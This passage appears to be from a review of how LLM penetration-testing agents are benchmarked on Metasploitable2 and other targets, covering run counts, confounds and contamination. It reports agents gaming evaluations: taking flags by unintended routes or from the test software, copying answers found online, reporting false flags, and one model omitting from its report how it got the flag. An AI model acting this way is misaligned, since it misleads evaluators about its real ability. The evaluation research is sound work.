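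The number of tasks also matters when borrowing advice from other fields. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points takes nine passes per tool, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36. But each of their passes covers 500 tasks, so good and bad luck largely even out within a pass. The standard deviation, or how far results typically fall from their average, was about 1.5 points.

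Chance affects coverage far more on a list of ten flaws, where each extra find adds 10 points. If a tool had an independent 57% chance of finding each flaw, the standard deviation between runs would be about 16 points. The real standard deviation is probably lower because some flaws are easy to find every time, but nine runs on Metasploitable2 would still be too few to detect a 2-point improvement.

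### What a few runs can show

Three successes in three runs are too few to show that a tool can reliably get into a service. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the success rates reasonably consistent with a result, runs from 44% to 100% in this case, so the tool might still fail more than half the time.

The table below gives the intervals for different numbers of runs. The last column uses the possible result closest to 60%, such as two successes out of three in the first row.

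| Runs | Interval if every run succeeds | Interval if about 60% succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 44% to 100% | 21% to 94% |
| 5 | 57% to 100% | 23% to 88% |
| 10 | 72% to 100% | 31% to 83% |
| 30 | 89% to 100% | 42% to 75% |
| 100 | 96% to 100% | 50% to 69% |

These intervals assume that each run has the same chance of success and does not affect the others. Leftover files and provider outages break that assumption, so the real uncertainty can be larger.

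For scores such as coverage, readers also need to know how much the runs differed. Huang and Zhu publish no totals for single runs and no standard deviations behind PenHeal's average of 5.67 flaws and PentestGPT's 4.33. The totals below are invented to match those averages:

| | PenHeal | PentestGPT | Standard deviation of each | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady tools | 5, 6, 6 | 4, 4, 5 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
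| Erratic tools | 3, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 7 | 2.5 | 0.55 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two tools were equally good. PenHeal's lead would be fairly convincing if each tool's results varied little between runs, but if they varied a lot, equally good tools would produce a gap that large more than half the time. Huang and Zhu did not report the six numbers that would show which case is closer to the truth.

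A tool's total score can also stay steady while its individual results vary from run to run. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding tool went through the same set of tests five times. Its overall score barely changed, averaging 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet of the 32 checks in that score, the tool passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and got mixed results on the other 16. A paper on Metasploitable2 would be more useful if it reported how often the tool found each flaw, because the total matters little to a company that has only one of those flaws.

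Conde and colleagues accept that many researchers can do only a few runs. They advise reporting a p-value together with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two tools' average results divided by the typical variation between runs. They also rightly warn that a high p-value from a few runs does not show that two tools are equal, which people often forget.

Ethiack reports that PentAGI beat Strix by 12 percentage points on F1 when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a p-value of 0.058 and a Cohen's d of 2.2. The p-value just misses the usual 0.05 threshold, but Ethiack regards the large d as clear evidence of a relevant difference. The d adds less support than it seems to, because it comes from the same three runs per tool as the p-value. With equal numbers of runs, the test statistic behind the p-value is d multiplied by a constant, which is 1.22 for three runs each. If three runs land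 close together by luck, d will be too large and the p-value too small.

### Four models, 100 runs each

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) is the largest study of repeat runs in this field. Erdem ran four models 100 times each in the same harness, with the same instructions and a limit of 25 steps. The target had three flawed services: the Juice Shop web application with an SQL injection flaw, a remote-login service (SSH) with a weak password, and a file server (FTP) that let anyone list confidential files.

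The models were small or already dated when Erdem ran the study in March 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. The variation between runs is more interesting. The table shows how many of each model's 100 runs exploited none, one, two or all three of the services. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | None | One | Two | All three | Average per run |
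| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 | 2.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 | 1.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 | 1.65 |

Claude ranks second on complete successes, but GPT-4o-mini ranks second on the average number of services. Even with 100 runs each, the gap between 61 and 56 complete successes could easily be chance, because the 95% intervals (51% to 70% and 46% to 65%) overlap widely.

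If the true success rates are 85% for Gemini and 56% for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini would come out ahead in 64% of studies with three runs per model. The two would tie in 26%, and GPT-4o-mini would come out ahead in about 9%. Detecting this gap 80% of the time with a standard test would take about 37 runs per model.

Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target, which is enough to detect very large differences, such as 75% against 35%. For medium-sized differences, Erdem suggests closer to 100 runs.

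The models also failed in different ways. In 52 runs, Qwen reported that it had finished before it had exploited everything. GPT-4o-mini did the same in 21 runs and ran out of steps in 23. Gemini stopped almost immediately in eight runs because the target did not respond to the usual check for whether a machine is switched on. An average score alone would not show that Qwen might need a better rule for when to stop, while GPT-4o-mini might benefit from more steps.

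Successful runs varied too. GPT-4o-mini went through a different sequence of stages in each of its 56 complete successes, so the logs of five successful runs will show only a small part of what the tool might do.

More runs make a score more precise, but they don't correct a poor definition of success. The definition here was lenient; for the file server, a model only had to list the files. Gemini did so in 85 runs but read the passwords stored there in only 2, while Qwen read them in 60. If success had required reading the passwords, Gemini would have dropped from first place to last.

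### Outages and other failed runs

Claude's 61% should be read with caution because server overloads cut short 39 of its 100 runs, most of them before Claude had exploited anything. Of the 1,135 requests that the harness sent to Anthropic, 91 failed because the company's servers were overloaded. The harness retried after some kinds of error but not this one, and it ended the run if the error came at the third step or later.

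In an earlier draft, Erdem recorded these errors as refusals and reported that Claude refused for safety reasons 42% of the time. The harness used the same label for errors and refusals. The full logs showed that all 91 "refusals" were the same overload message, and that they arrived in about half a second, while real answers took two to five seconds. Erdem withdrew the claim and found no run in any of the four sets that ended because a model refused.

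The outages came in clusters. Claude exploited the web flaw in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its second 50. Erdem did all of Claude's runs in a single seven-hour session, although the study lasted 60 hours. Spreading them over the full period would probably have exposed fewer of them to the outages. A small study would have been even more vulnerable, because five runs early in the session could have produced a completely different result from five later on.

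If we drop the 39 runs that had an outage and then failed, Claude succeeded in 61 out of 61 and moves from second place to first. This is a bigger change than chance alone would normally cause with 100 runs. But the rule is slightly unfair, because it keeps three runs that had outages and still succeeded. A consistent rule would drop all 42 affected runs, which leaves 58 successes out of 58.

Claude's success rate is 100% under both rules, but the choice of rule can matter for other tools. Suppose a tool succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, and minor outages affect 20 of the successes and 20 of the failures without changing any results. Dropping only the 20 affected failures raises the success rate to 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Dropping all 40 affected runs leaves 30 successes out of 60, which is the correct 50%. Dropping all affected runs can still favour a tool slightly, because long runs in which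 the tool struggles involve more requests and are more likely to hit an outage.

Claude's published success rates count runs affected by the outages as failures, so they understate what the model can do when the service is available. Erdem argues that the outages make the rates less precise but do not bias them, which would be true if the rates left out those runs.

Both figures are useful. The 61% measures how often the whole tool worked in that session, including the provider and a harness that did not retry. A company choosing a tool should care about that rate, although a better retry rule might prevent many of the failures. The 58 out of 58 measures how the model performs when nothing interrupts it, which matters more to someone comparing models. Lovelace and colleagues took this second approach on Metasploitable2 by excluding interrupted runs. It would help if researchers published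 both figures and the number of runs that ended for each reason, and chose the rule for dropping runs before seeing the results.

Replacing failed runs can hide outages. Erdem's software deleted any run in which every request failed and retried it up to three times. The worst outages would therefore not appear in the 100 runs, while milder ones would count as failures.

The comparison between models has several other weaknesses, which Erdem discloses:

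- **Temperature:** Erdem meant to use 0.3 for all four models. The requests to Anthropic left the setting out, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0.
- **Conversation history:** Qwen could see the whole conversation, while the other three models saw only the start and roughly the last five exchanges. This may have helped Qwen reuse a password from one service on another, which it did in 57 runs. But GPT-4o-mini did the same in 49 runs with the shorter history, so memory can't be the whole explanation.
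- **A shared cache:** A program for testing databases kept results from earlier runs, and 398 of the 400 runs started with that cache already filled. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds per run and did not change the number of steps.
- **Separate machines:** Claude and Qwen attacked one copy of the target, and Gemini and GPT-4o-mini attacked another with the same configuration. Each copy served for 200 runs without a reset in between.

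These problems probably don't explain a gap as wide as 85 to 25, but they make it hard to say why two models with closer scores differed. They also show that a large number of runs does not make an experiment well controlled.

### Averages, retries and pooled findings

Researchers can summarise the same runs in several ways. The average success rate estimates the chance that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is relevant when the user can keep trying. A stricter measure is the chance that all k runs succeed.

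At Qwen's 25% success rate per run, the chance of at least one success in three runs is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, but the chance of three successes is 0.25³, or under 2%. The table shows the same calculations for all four of Erdem's models.

| Model | One run | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85% | 99.7% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 94% | 23% |
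| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 91% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25% | 58% | Under 2% |

The top three models look almost equally good if one success in three attempts is enough, but Gemini is far ahead if every attempt has to work. These calculations are valid only if the runs are independent, and Claude's were not. Three runs in quick succession would often have hit the same outage and failed together, so 94% is too high an estimate of the chance that at least one of them would succeed.

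Pass@k also needs more than k runs to be informative. With three runs on one task, pass@3 can only come out as 0% or 100%. The usual solution is to do more runs and work out what share of all possible groups of k contain a success. If m is the number of runs and c the number of successes:

pass@k = 1 − (groups of k from the m − c failures ÷ groups of k from all m runs)

For example, suppose three of ten runs succeeded. Ten runs contain 120 groups of three, and 35 of those groups contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. Only one group contains only successes, so the chance that all three runs in a group succeed is 1/120, or under 1%.

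For a set of tasks, researchers have to apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Applying it to the overall success rate can give a badly wrong estimate. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt. If every task had been equally hard, the model would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts, and 0.5% of them all five times. The real figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The model solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts made little difference on those tasks. Retries on Metasploitable2 will likewise help only with flaws that a tool finds some of the time.

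The equivalent for a list of flaws is pooling, where researchers merge the findings from several runs, remove duplicates and score the result as if it came from one long test. Huang and Zhu don't break down PenHeal's 17 finds by flaw, so the pooled total could be from 6 to all 10 of the entries on the list, and the number found in every run could be from 0 to 5.

When Conde and colleagues pooled three runs for each of their tools, the benefit varied. Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to find different flaws each time, so pooling nearly doubled its recall, and its precision stayed fairly high. PentAGI with the same model mostly repeated itself. According to Ethiack, 75% of PentAGI's correct findings turned up in all three runs. Repeat runs mainly added false reports for the user to check, and PentAGI's precision dropped sharply.

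The paper reports that pooling makes no substantial difference to the ranking, while Ethiack's article on the same work says that it sometimes does. The article also includes Ethiack's own tool, which may explain the difference. Even in the paper, Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best pooled result on a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. A buyer who plans to run a tool repeatedly should therefore look at pooled results, because the tool with the best average may not be the best after several runs.

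A company that wants to check whether a fix worked needs a tool that finds the flaw every time. Suppose a tool finds a certain flaw in 25% of runs. The company applies a fix and runs the tool three more times, and it doesn't report the flaw. Even if the fix did nothing, there was a 42% chance of that result. The company would need 11 runs in a row without the flaw being reported to bring that chance below 5%.

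## Can two tools be compared fairly on one machine?

A tool's score on Metasploitable2 depends on the language model, the harness, the books or attack lists that the researchers supplied, the help that people gave, and the rule for ending each run. Published comparisons often change several of these at once, so a higher score may not be due to a better language model.

### PenHeal had books and its rivals had people

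In Huang and Zhu's comparison, PenHeal found an average of 5.67 of ten listed flaws. It ran by itself, while a person steered PentestGPT and GPT-4, and only PenHeal could look things up in two penetration-testing books.

The operator's help probably raised the baselines' scores, since it partly substituted for the prompt that tells PenHeal to ignore known flaws. Without that prompt, PenHeal found 1.67 flaws, fewer than GPT-4 found with an operator's help. An operator can also lower a score by giving up on a promising attack too soon. Huang and Zhu do not report how often the operator stepped in.

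The books raised PenHeal's score. One is a guide to Metasploit. In the paper's example, a task about Samba brings up a passage on a ready-made attack against that service. The table shows which combinations Huang and Zhu tested.

| Tool | Flaws found without the books | With the books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PenHeal, running alone | 2.33 | 5.67 |
| PentestGPT, steered by a person | 4.33 | Not tested |
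| GPT-4, steered by a person | 2 | Not tested |

Without the books, PenHeal found about half as many flaws as PentestGPT and hardly more than GPT-4. That comparison isn't fair either, because PenHeal then had neither the books nor a person. A fair comparison needs two results that are missing.

Some evidence suggests that PentestGPT would have done better with extra reference material. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), who include several of PentestGPT's original developers, gave it documentation for tools it had been misusing or lacked. Its success rate on XBOW, a set of 104 web-security challenges, rose from 27% to 38%. The same proportional gain on Metasploitable2 would raise its result from 4.33 flaws to about 6.1, ahead of PenHeal. The gain could easily differ on another target, but PenHeal's lead is small enough that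 the books might explain all of it.

A knowledge base can also lower a tool's score. When Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the knowledge bases from six tools in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, three scored clearly higher, including one that went from 42 to 57. Passages that did not fit the target had sent the tools after the wrong flaws. Knowledge bases helped reliably only when they held tested attack code for specific known flaws. Metasploitable2 is full of known flaws, so PenHeal's books probably helped more there than they would on most machines.

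Researchers can at least count how often each tool needs human help. When Huang and colleagues tested their rebuilt PenHeal alongside five other tools, they recorded each time a person had to intervene. The totals below sum these interventions across seven kinds of task.

| Tool | Human interventions |
| --- | --- |
| PenHeal | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 23 |
| Gemini | 27 |
| Claude | 29 |
| PentestGPT | 34 |
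| AutoAttacker | 49 |

PenHeal and PentestGPT both completed all the reconnaissance sub-tasks, but PentestGPT needed seven interventions and PenHeal needed none. Their completion rates alone would make them look equally good at that stage.

### How much of PentestChain's score comes from the model?

PentestChain has a table of 41 hand-written entries, each of which links a port number and a piece of text, usually the version name that a service reports, to an attack in Metasploit. The software checks this table first and, if an entry matches, prepares the attack without using the model. It prompts the model for an attack only when nothing matches, and then checks that the suggested attack exists.

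Patel and Almaiah report that the table handled most services on Metasploitable2 before the model was used. They trace only one attack to the model's suggestion, and it failed. The attack was an attempt to exploit Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, on a service that did not reveal its version.

The table also had an advantage on this machine because Patel and Almaiah had adjusted their tool to it before scoring the tool there. Metasploitable2 was the target in their development environment, and they changed the table's format partly because attacks on backdoors such as the one in the FTP server were failing.

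The same table reportedly also worked on other vulnerable machines without changes. This is partly reassuring, but one of the matches was EternalBlue, a Windows attack, on a machine that ran Linux. The table had no match on the up-to-date Debian machine that PentestChain failed to get into. That fits the idea that PentestChain's successes come mostly from the table, although a skilled tester might have failed on that machine too.

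Patel and Almaiah have planned four tests, all of which use a model. The test without the table, which they have not run, should show how much the table contributes. The other three change how other software controls the tool, restrict which model providers it can use, and try larger models.

The scores cannot show what the model adds until someone tests PentestChain without it. That test should be easy to add, because the tool already has a fixed rule to fall back on in each of the model's nine roles. If the tool opened the same five sessions with every model switched off, the model would have contributed nothing to those break-ins, though it might still improve the tool's report.

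### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To find out whether one harness is better than another, researchers need to give both tools:

- the same target, restored from the same copy with the same settings before each run
- the same version of the same model
- the same attack software, documents and word lists
- the same rules for human help
- the same limit on time, tokens or money
- the same stopping rule and the same test of success

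Researchers also need to rerun the baselines with the same model, because a published score usually comes from an older one. In Deng and colleagues' results on XBOW, VulnBot, a tool with several cooperating models, solved 45% of the tasks with GPT-5. PentestGPT solved 27% with GPT-4o and 42% with GPT-5. Comparing VulnBot with the older PentestGPT score would suggest an 18-point lead, but the lead is only 3 points when both tools use GPT-5.

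Rerunning a baseline can bias the comparison, because researchers know their own tool better than a rival's and have more reason to fix its problems. One safeguard is to reproduce a published result for the baseline before testing it on a new target.

Using the same model for every tool can favor some tools over others, because developers often build a harness around one model's strengths and weaknesses. Patel and Almaiah plan to run each baseline in its strongest documented configuration instead. That would suit a buyer who wants the best complete tool, but if the models differ, a reader can't tell whether the harness or the model caused the difference in results. A good paper could report both comparisons.

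The stopping rule matters because a tool can report success when it has not succeeded. In many tests, success means retrieving a "flag", a secret string hidden on the target. Eight of the 13 specialised tools that Peng and colleagues tested reported a false flag, such as a piece of encoded text, at least once. If the run stops when the tool reports success, a false flag can end a run that might have succeeded. An outside check can reject the false flag and let the tool continue.

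The programs available to a tool may matter less than expected. When Peng and colleagues gave one tool, CyberStrikeAI, fewer programs, its score hardly changed. Tools that lacked a specialised program often wrote their own Python code, though this worked less well on hard tasks.

### Scanners, scripts and coding tools as baselines

Neither Huang and Zhu nor Patel and Almaiah ran a conventional scanner, though Patel and Almaiah describe Nessus and other commercial scanners in a table of related systems. A scanner is cheap to run and might well match PenHeal's 57% coverage, because its database probably includes many of Metasploitable2's flaws, which are old and well documented.

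The usual objection to such a comparison is that scanners do not exploit the flaws they find. Patel and Almaiah explain that this is deliberate, because even a harmless exploit is too risky on a company's live systems. Researchers can allow for this difference by comparing the scanner only on suspected flaws.

For confirmed exploitation, the natural baseline is a script that matches services with known attacks and tries each one. PentestChain without its model would be close to such a script. If a language-model tool can't beat the script on Metasploitable2, the model is not adding much to the break-ins there. The script's author should not consult the machine's documentation while writing it, though, because a list of attacks chosen for Metasploitable2 could get a nearly perfect score and would be useless as a comparison. It would be fairer to use an existing general list, or to finish the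 script before choosing the target.

A third option is a general coding tool with a short prompt. Peng and colleagues compared two of these, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with 13 specialised open-source tools. They ran every tool on XBOW challenges under the same conditions, with DeepSeek v3.2 as the main model. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 logs.

The general coding tools Kimi CLI and Claude Code scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the specialised tools. Three specialised tools that used a single agent (one model working through the task by itself) also ranked in the top six on the easy and medium challenges. Specialised harnesses can still be worthwhile, since one of them, LuaN1aoAgent, scored 83, and 90 without its knowledge base. But a new tool that beats only PentestGPT may still be worse than a general coding tool that took no effort to adapt.

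### Does the model or the harness matter more?

Deng and colleagues tested five tools with four models each, so we can compare both the tools and the models. The table shows the percentage of XBOW tasks that each combination solved, taking the best of three trials.

| Tool | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PentestGPT | 27 | 42 | 36 | 39 |
| AutoPT | 28 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
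| PentestAgent | 34 | 49 | 42 | 46 |
| VulnBot | 39 | 45 | 44 | 46 |
| Cochise | 34 | 43 | 39 | 39 |

The best and worst tools differ by 9 to 12 points when they use the same model. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the same tool adds 6 to 15 points, so the choice of model matters about as much as the choice of tool here. The best tool also changes, from VulnBot with GPT-4o to PentestAgent with GPT-5, so a ranking from one model may not hold for another.

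The documentation that Deng and colleagues added to PentestGPT raised its score by 11 points, nearly the full 12-point gap between the tools with GPT-4o, and moved it from last place to within a point of the leader. A ranking of harnesses can therefore depend on which tool has better documentation.

Deng and colleagues argue that the differences between existing tools shrink as models improve, because many harness features make up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They report that the gap on XBOW fell from 44% to 22.5%, but these are percentages of the lowest score, which rose. The gap itself only fell from 12 points to 9.

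They also tested the tools on 13 vulnerable machines and report that the gap there narrowed from two machines to one. That comparison excludes Cochise, which compromised four machines with every model. If we include it, the gap doubles from two machines to four. Leaving it out can be justified, since its developers built it for Windows company networks and it did best on the only such network in the study. But that result also shows that the choice of target can decide which tool wins.

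Harnesses still matter with strong models. PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues' own new tool, solved up to 91% of XBOW with Claude Opus 4.5, while the best baseline solved 61%. They attribute much of its advantage on longer attacks to a planner that estimates how hard each line of attack will be and abandons unpromising ones.

The opposite experiment keeps one harness and changes the model. The minimal Cochise harness from 2026, which shares a name with the tool in the table, suits this experiment because it has fewer special features that could favour one model.

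### Some designs get more guesses

David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, found that design had a much larger effect than the choice of model. They built 20 small programs with one flaw each and tested five ways of organising the work, using the same prompts, software and 30-minute limit. They ran each design with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, both with and without access to the program's source code, for a total of 600 runs, one for each combination. Ordinary software that had the answers scored the runs.

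The best and worst designs differed by 27.5 percentage points in confirmed detections, while the best and worst models differed by 4.5 points. However, the designs also differed in how many guesses they could test. The cost per run below is calculated from the published costs per success.

| Design | Guesses it can test | Confirmed detections | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central planner | Its first choice only | 36.7% | 4 cents |
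| Three agents that vote | The winner, then the runner-up | 45.8% | 10 cents |
| Two branches | One from each branch | 51.7% | 8 cents |
| Single agent | Its whole list, until one works | 50.8% | 3 cents |
| Three independent agents | Three whole lists | 64.2% | 9 cents |

The design with one guess did worst and the design with three lists did best, so much of the apparent effect of architecture may come from the number of attempts. A central planner that could also try its second and third choices might do considerably better.

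The table also shows that tools with the same time limit can spend different amounts of money. Three independent agents cost about three times as much as one, and the extra detections cost about 47 cents each. The winning design is almost the same as running the single agent three times and keeping the best result, which a researcher could do for the same money.

The three models performed similarly on very small programs, but a much weaker model would have widened the gap, so the result does not show that the choice of model is unimportant. Access to the source code mattered more than either the model or the design, raising confirmed detections from 32.7% to 67.0%. Readers could therefore learn very little about two tools from a comparison in which only one could see the code.

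### Adding functions one at a time

Another way to study a harness is to add one function and change nothing else. Huang and colleagues did this with AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal, all running on GPT-4. They tested five functions: a shared memory of earlier results, messages between the tool's components, a check that blocks needless commands, a planner that changes course after a failure, and live monitoring of the network. The last row of the table is calculated.

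| | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-tasks completed at the start | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Gain from shared memory | 12.3 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Gain from messages | 15.6 | 16.2 | 11.8 |
| Gain from blocking needless commands | 14.1 | 12.9 | 6.6 |
| Gain from replanning | 27.1 | 11.0 | 20.3 |
| Gain from live monitoring | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Starting score plus all gains | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

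The reported gains from adding one function, which reach 27 points, look more like a division of each tool's failures among five causes. They add up to exactly 100% for each of the three tools, which is very unlikely for gains measured separately, because some functions should overlap and some sub-tasks should remain unsolved. The paper does not explain the pattern.

The five-point gain from live monitoring also seems too large. Huang and colleagues say that monitoring fixes the tools' failure to intercept Telnet passwords, but that appears to be only one of the 204 sub-tasks, so it should add about half a point. These functions plausibly help, but the sizes of the gains are not reliable enough to use.

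### ProjectDiscovery's audit

In *Watching Agents Work*, an audit published by the security vendor ProjectDiscovery, Koyalwar compares groups of models on 54 vulnerable web applications. Four open models together solved 52, and a group of Anthropic's closed models solved 48. Koyalwar declines to call the open models better, because changes to the harness alone moved the results by more than four targets.

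This is a sensible reading, though Koyalwar's article doesn't say what the harness changes were or how much each one mattered. ProjectDiscovery also sells security-testing software, so it has an interest in the view that the software around a model matters. Another weakness of the group totals is that adding models can only raise them. The best open model, Kimi K3, solved 45 targets by itself, and the other three added seven more.

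Koyalwar also read the logs of 54 failures. In 46 of them, the model had attacked the right flaw but could not complete the attack, which may help explain why the harness can matter so much. One model worked out the whole attack and then failed because of a single badly encoded character. Another read the correct name of a machine but sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong one. A harness that checks commands before sending them might catch some of these mistakes without any change to the model.

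The harness can also expose the flag by a route the test did not intend. Koyalwar checked a subset of runs for this and found that about a quarter got the flag by an unintended route. In one run, the model had a working SQL injection by the sixth step, but at the eleventh it found an exposed password and used that to take the flag instead. Its final report did not mention the password. In several other runs, the model took the flag from the testing software rather than the target. If one tool's harness leaves such a route open and another's closes it, the tools face different tests even on identical vulnerable machines.

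## Do the scores carry over to other systems?

A tool that does well on Metasploitable2 can exploit well-known flaws in old software on a machine that nobody is defending. Tools have usually scored much lower on targets with fewer flaws, longer attacks or some form of defence. But many of those lower scores come from models that are now outdated, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

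### Why Metasploitable2 is an easy target

Nearly every service on Metasploitable2 is vulnerable, so a tool that picks one at random will probably pick a vulnerable one. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses machines that each run one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones. On machines with eight services, a random pick is right one time in eight.

Metasploitable2's flaws are also so well known that the Metasploit collection contains working attacks for many of them. Metasploit is less useful against other targets. When Yang and colleagues searched it for attacks that fitted the flaws in PentestEval, their set of 346 tasks, they solved only 5.6% of the exploit-writing tasks.

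The flaws are also mostly independent. In a company network, an intruder might have to steal a password from one machine, use it on a second and find something there that opens a third. Deng and colleagues read the logs of 200 failed runs and found that tools often lost track during attacks like these. Some lost passwords they had already found, and others spent too long on one idea. Better documentation and software would have fixed 68% of the failures on web challenges that took one to three steps, but only 21% on a network where attacks took five to ten. Losing track matters much less on Metasploitable2, because the tool can get in through another service.

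Finally, Happe and Cito point out that real networks have software that detects intruders, administrators who change settings, and staff whose everyday activity can help or hinder an attack. Test machines usually have none of these. Defenses can make a large difference to scores. According to He and colleagues, every tool tested on PACEbench scored zero on the tasks that required getting past a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests.

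### Has the model seen the answers?

Metasploitable2 has been public since 2012, and Rapid7's guide explains how to get into many of its services. The training data of current models probably includes that guide and many walkthroughs by other people. Having a test's answers in the training data is called contamination.

Memorisation of a specific target is hard to separate from ordinary expertise. A model might use the FTP server's version number to identify a known backdoor, as a human tester would, and that knowledge would help on any machine running the same version. If the model instead recognises the machine as Metasploitable2 and tries port 1524 because a walkthrough lists it, that knowledge is useless on other machines. Both finds add the same amount to the coverage score.

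Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, measured the problem more directly using capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve security puzzles to find secret strings. They tested three models in two harnesses on 180 problems from contests held between 2017 and 2023, then entered the same tools in five live contests in 2025, before anyone had published solutions. The tools solved 14.4% of the old problems and 6.3% of the new ones. Contamination may explain part of that gap, but the live contests may also have been harder.

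A second experiment by Lee and colleagues avoids that difficulty by testing models on one set of old problems with and without an instruction to rely on their own reasoning and not use prior knowledge of the assignment. With the instruction, the two models they could still access solved 35 of 360 problems (9.7%), down from 49 (13.6%). If we treat the results as independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. We also don't know whether a model can obey such an instruction or merely becomes more reluctant to use legitimate knowledge.

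The strongest evidence concerns a related problem, looking up the answers during the test. Lee and colleagues gave one tool a web search function, and its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. With three models and 180 problems, those rates correspond to 68 and 130 solved problems, a gain of 62. The logs contained 71 cases of what the researchers call cheating. In 63, the tool copied the secret string from an outside source, and in 8 it followed a published solution. One run installed the test's own software package and read the answer from it. Some of the 71 cases may involve problems the tool could have solved anyway, but cheating could account for most or all of the improvement.

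The tool found the answers to these 71 cases online, and the 29% drop in success comes from the separate test with the changed instruction. He et al. mix up the two experiments when they describe the cases as memorisation and say that success fell by 29% after their removal.

A tool with internet access could find Rapid7's guide to Metasploitable2 with a single search. Cutting off the internet would prevent this, but Lee and colleagues object that human players also search for techniques and that a tool without search can't show its full ability. A reasonable compromise is to allow searches, keep the logs, and report separately any run in which the tool opened a page about the target.

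### Finding old flaws and exploiting them

Contamination may affect some parts of the work more than others. Yang and colleagues divided the tasks in PentestEval by whether the flaw was public before each model's training data ended. All nine models were better at finding the older flaws. Their lists of weaknesses overlapped more with the experts' lists, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 (calculated from the published results). But all nine were worse at writing working attacks for the older flaws, and their success rates averaged 49 percentage points lower.

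Yang and colleagues conclude that contamination had a limited effect, because the older flaws gave no consistent advantage across the stages. But the older flaws did give a perfectly consistent advantage in finding flaws, which is much of what detection coverage measures on Metasploitable2.

The comparison can't prove that memory caused the difference. The newer group includes badly configured services and other weaknesses without CVE numbers, which are harder for anyone to find. The models also planned web searches to find weaknesses, and older flaws usually have more pages written about them.

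### Published remedies for contamination

The most common remedy is to test a model only on flaws published after its training data ends. Happe and Cito note that a CVE's publication date is an unreliable guide, because research or attack code may have appeared earlier. The rule also excludes older techniques that still matter in practice.

A benchmark built from new flaws soon becomes dated, because later models have later training cutoffs. PentestEval contains 291 flaws and other weaknesses. Of these, 72 (25%) were public before GPT-3.5 Turbo's training cutoff, and 197 (68%) were public before the cutoff of Qwen-Plus, a later model.

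Happe and Cito recommend randomising the usernames, passwords, machine names and file paths in each copy of a target, so that a model that has memorised a walkthrough would try the wrong password. This would work for some of Metasploitable2, but a few of its details are part of the flaws. For example, an administrator password that matches the username is a weakness because an attacker can guess it, and a random password would remove that weakness. Researchers could change the username and password together, but they can't disguise the version of the FTP server without hiding the evidence that a tester would normally use.

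They also suggest putting marker strings in the target and its documentation. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the test. A marker can reveal contamination but not prevent it, and people who copy a walkthrough may leave the marker out. It is also too late to add one to the many existing pages about Metasploitable2.

Live contests provide fresh problems, but researchers can't repeat them under the same conditions. Once a contest ends, players publish their solutions, and the next contest may be easier or harder. Researchers can repeat tests on Metasploitable2 because the file never changes, but its vulnerabilities are widely known.

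An undisclosed flaw is the surest protection against models recalling published solutions, as long as it stays secret. Yang and colleagues included one in PentestEval, and all nine models failed to identify it.

### The case for an old target

Metasploitable2 is more realistic than its age suggests. Happe and Cito observe that company networks often contain old protocols and services, which a test restricted to recent flaws would miss. Weak passwords and carelessly shared files can occur in systems of any age.

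They also distinguish security researchers, who may take programs apart or invent new attacks, from working penetration testers, who mostly look for bad settings and exploit known flaws. By that standard, Metasploitable2 is closer to a tester's daily work than a cryptography contest puzzle is.

Attacking Metasploitable2 only partly resembles a real penetration test. Testers often start inside a company's network, assuming an intruder has already got that far, and combine several minor weaknesses to reach something valuable. A tool might be good at exploiting old services one by one and still be poor at combining weaknesses. A score on Metasploitable2 is best read as evidence of how well a tool exploits known flaws on a single machine, which is a useful but small part of the job.

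### PentestChain on other targets

Patel and Almaiah ran PentestChain on four targets besides Metasploitable2. The table gives averages where there was more than one run.

| Target | Runs | Open ports | CVEs | Exploits "confirmed" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metasploitable2 | 4 | 26.8 | 34 | 12 |
| Training machine with many vulnerable web applications | 2 | 10 | 85 | 3 |
| Windows 7 | 2 | 422.5 | 44 | 1 |
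| Training machine with one vulnerable web application | 1 | 21 | 14 | 0 |
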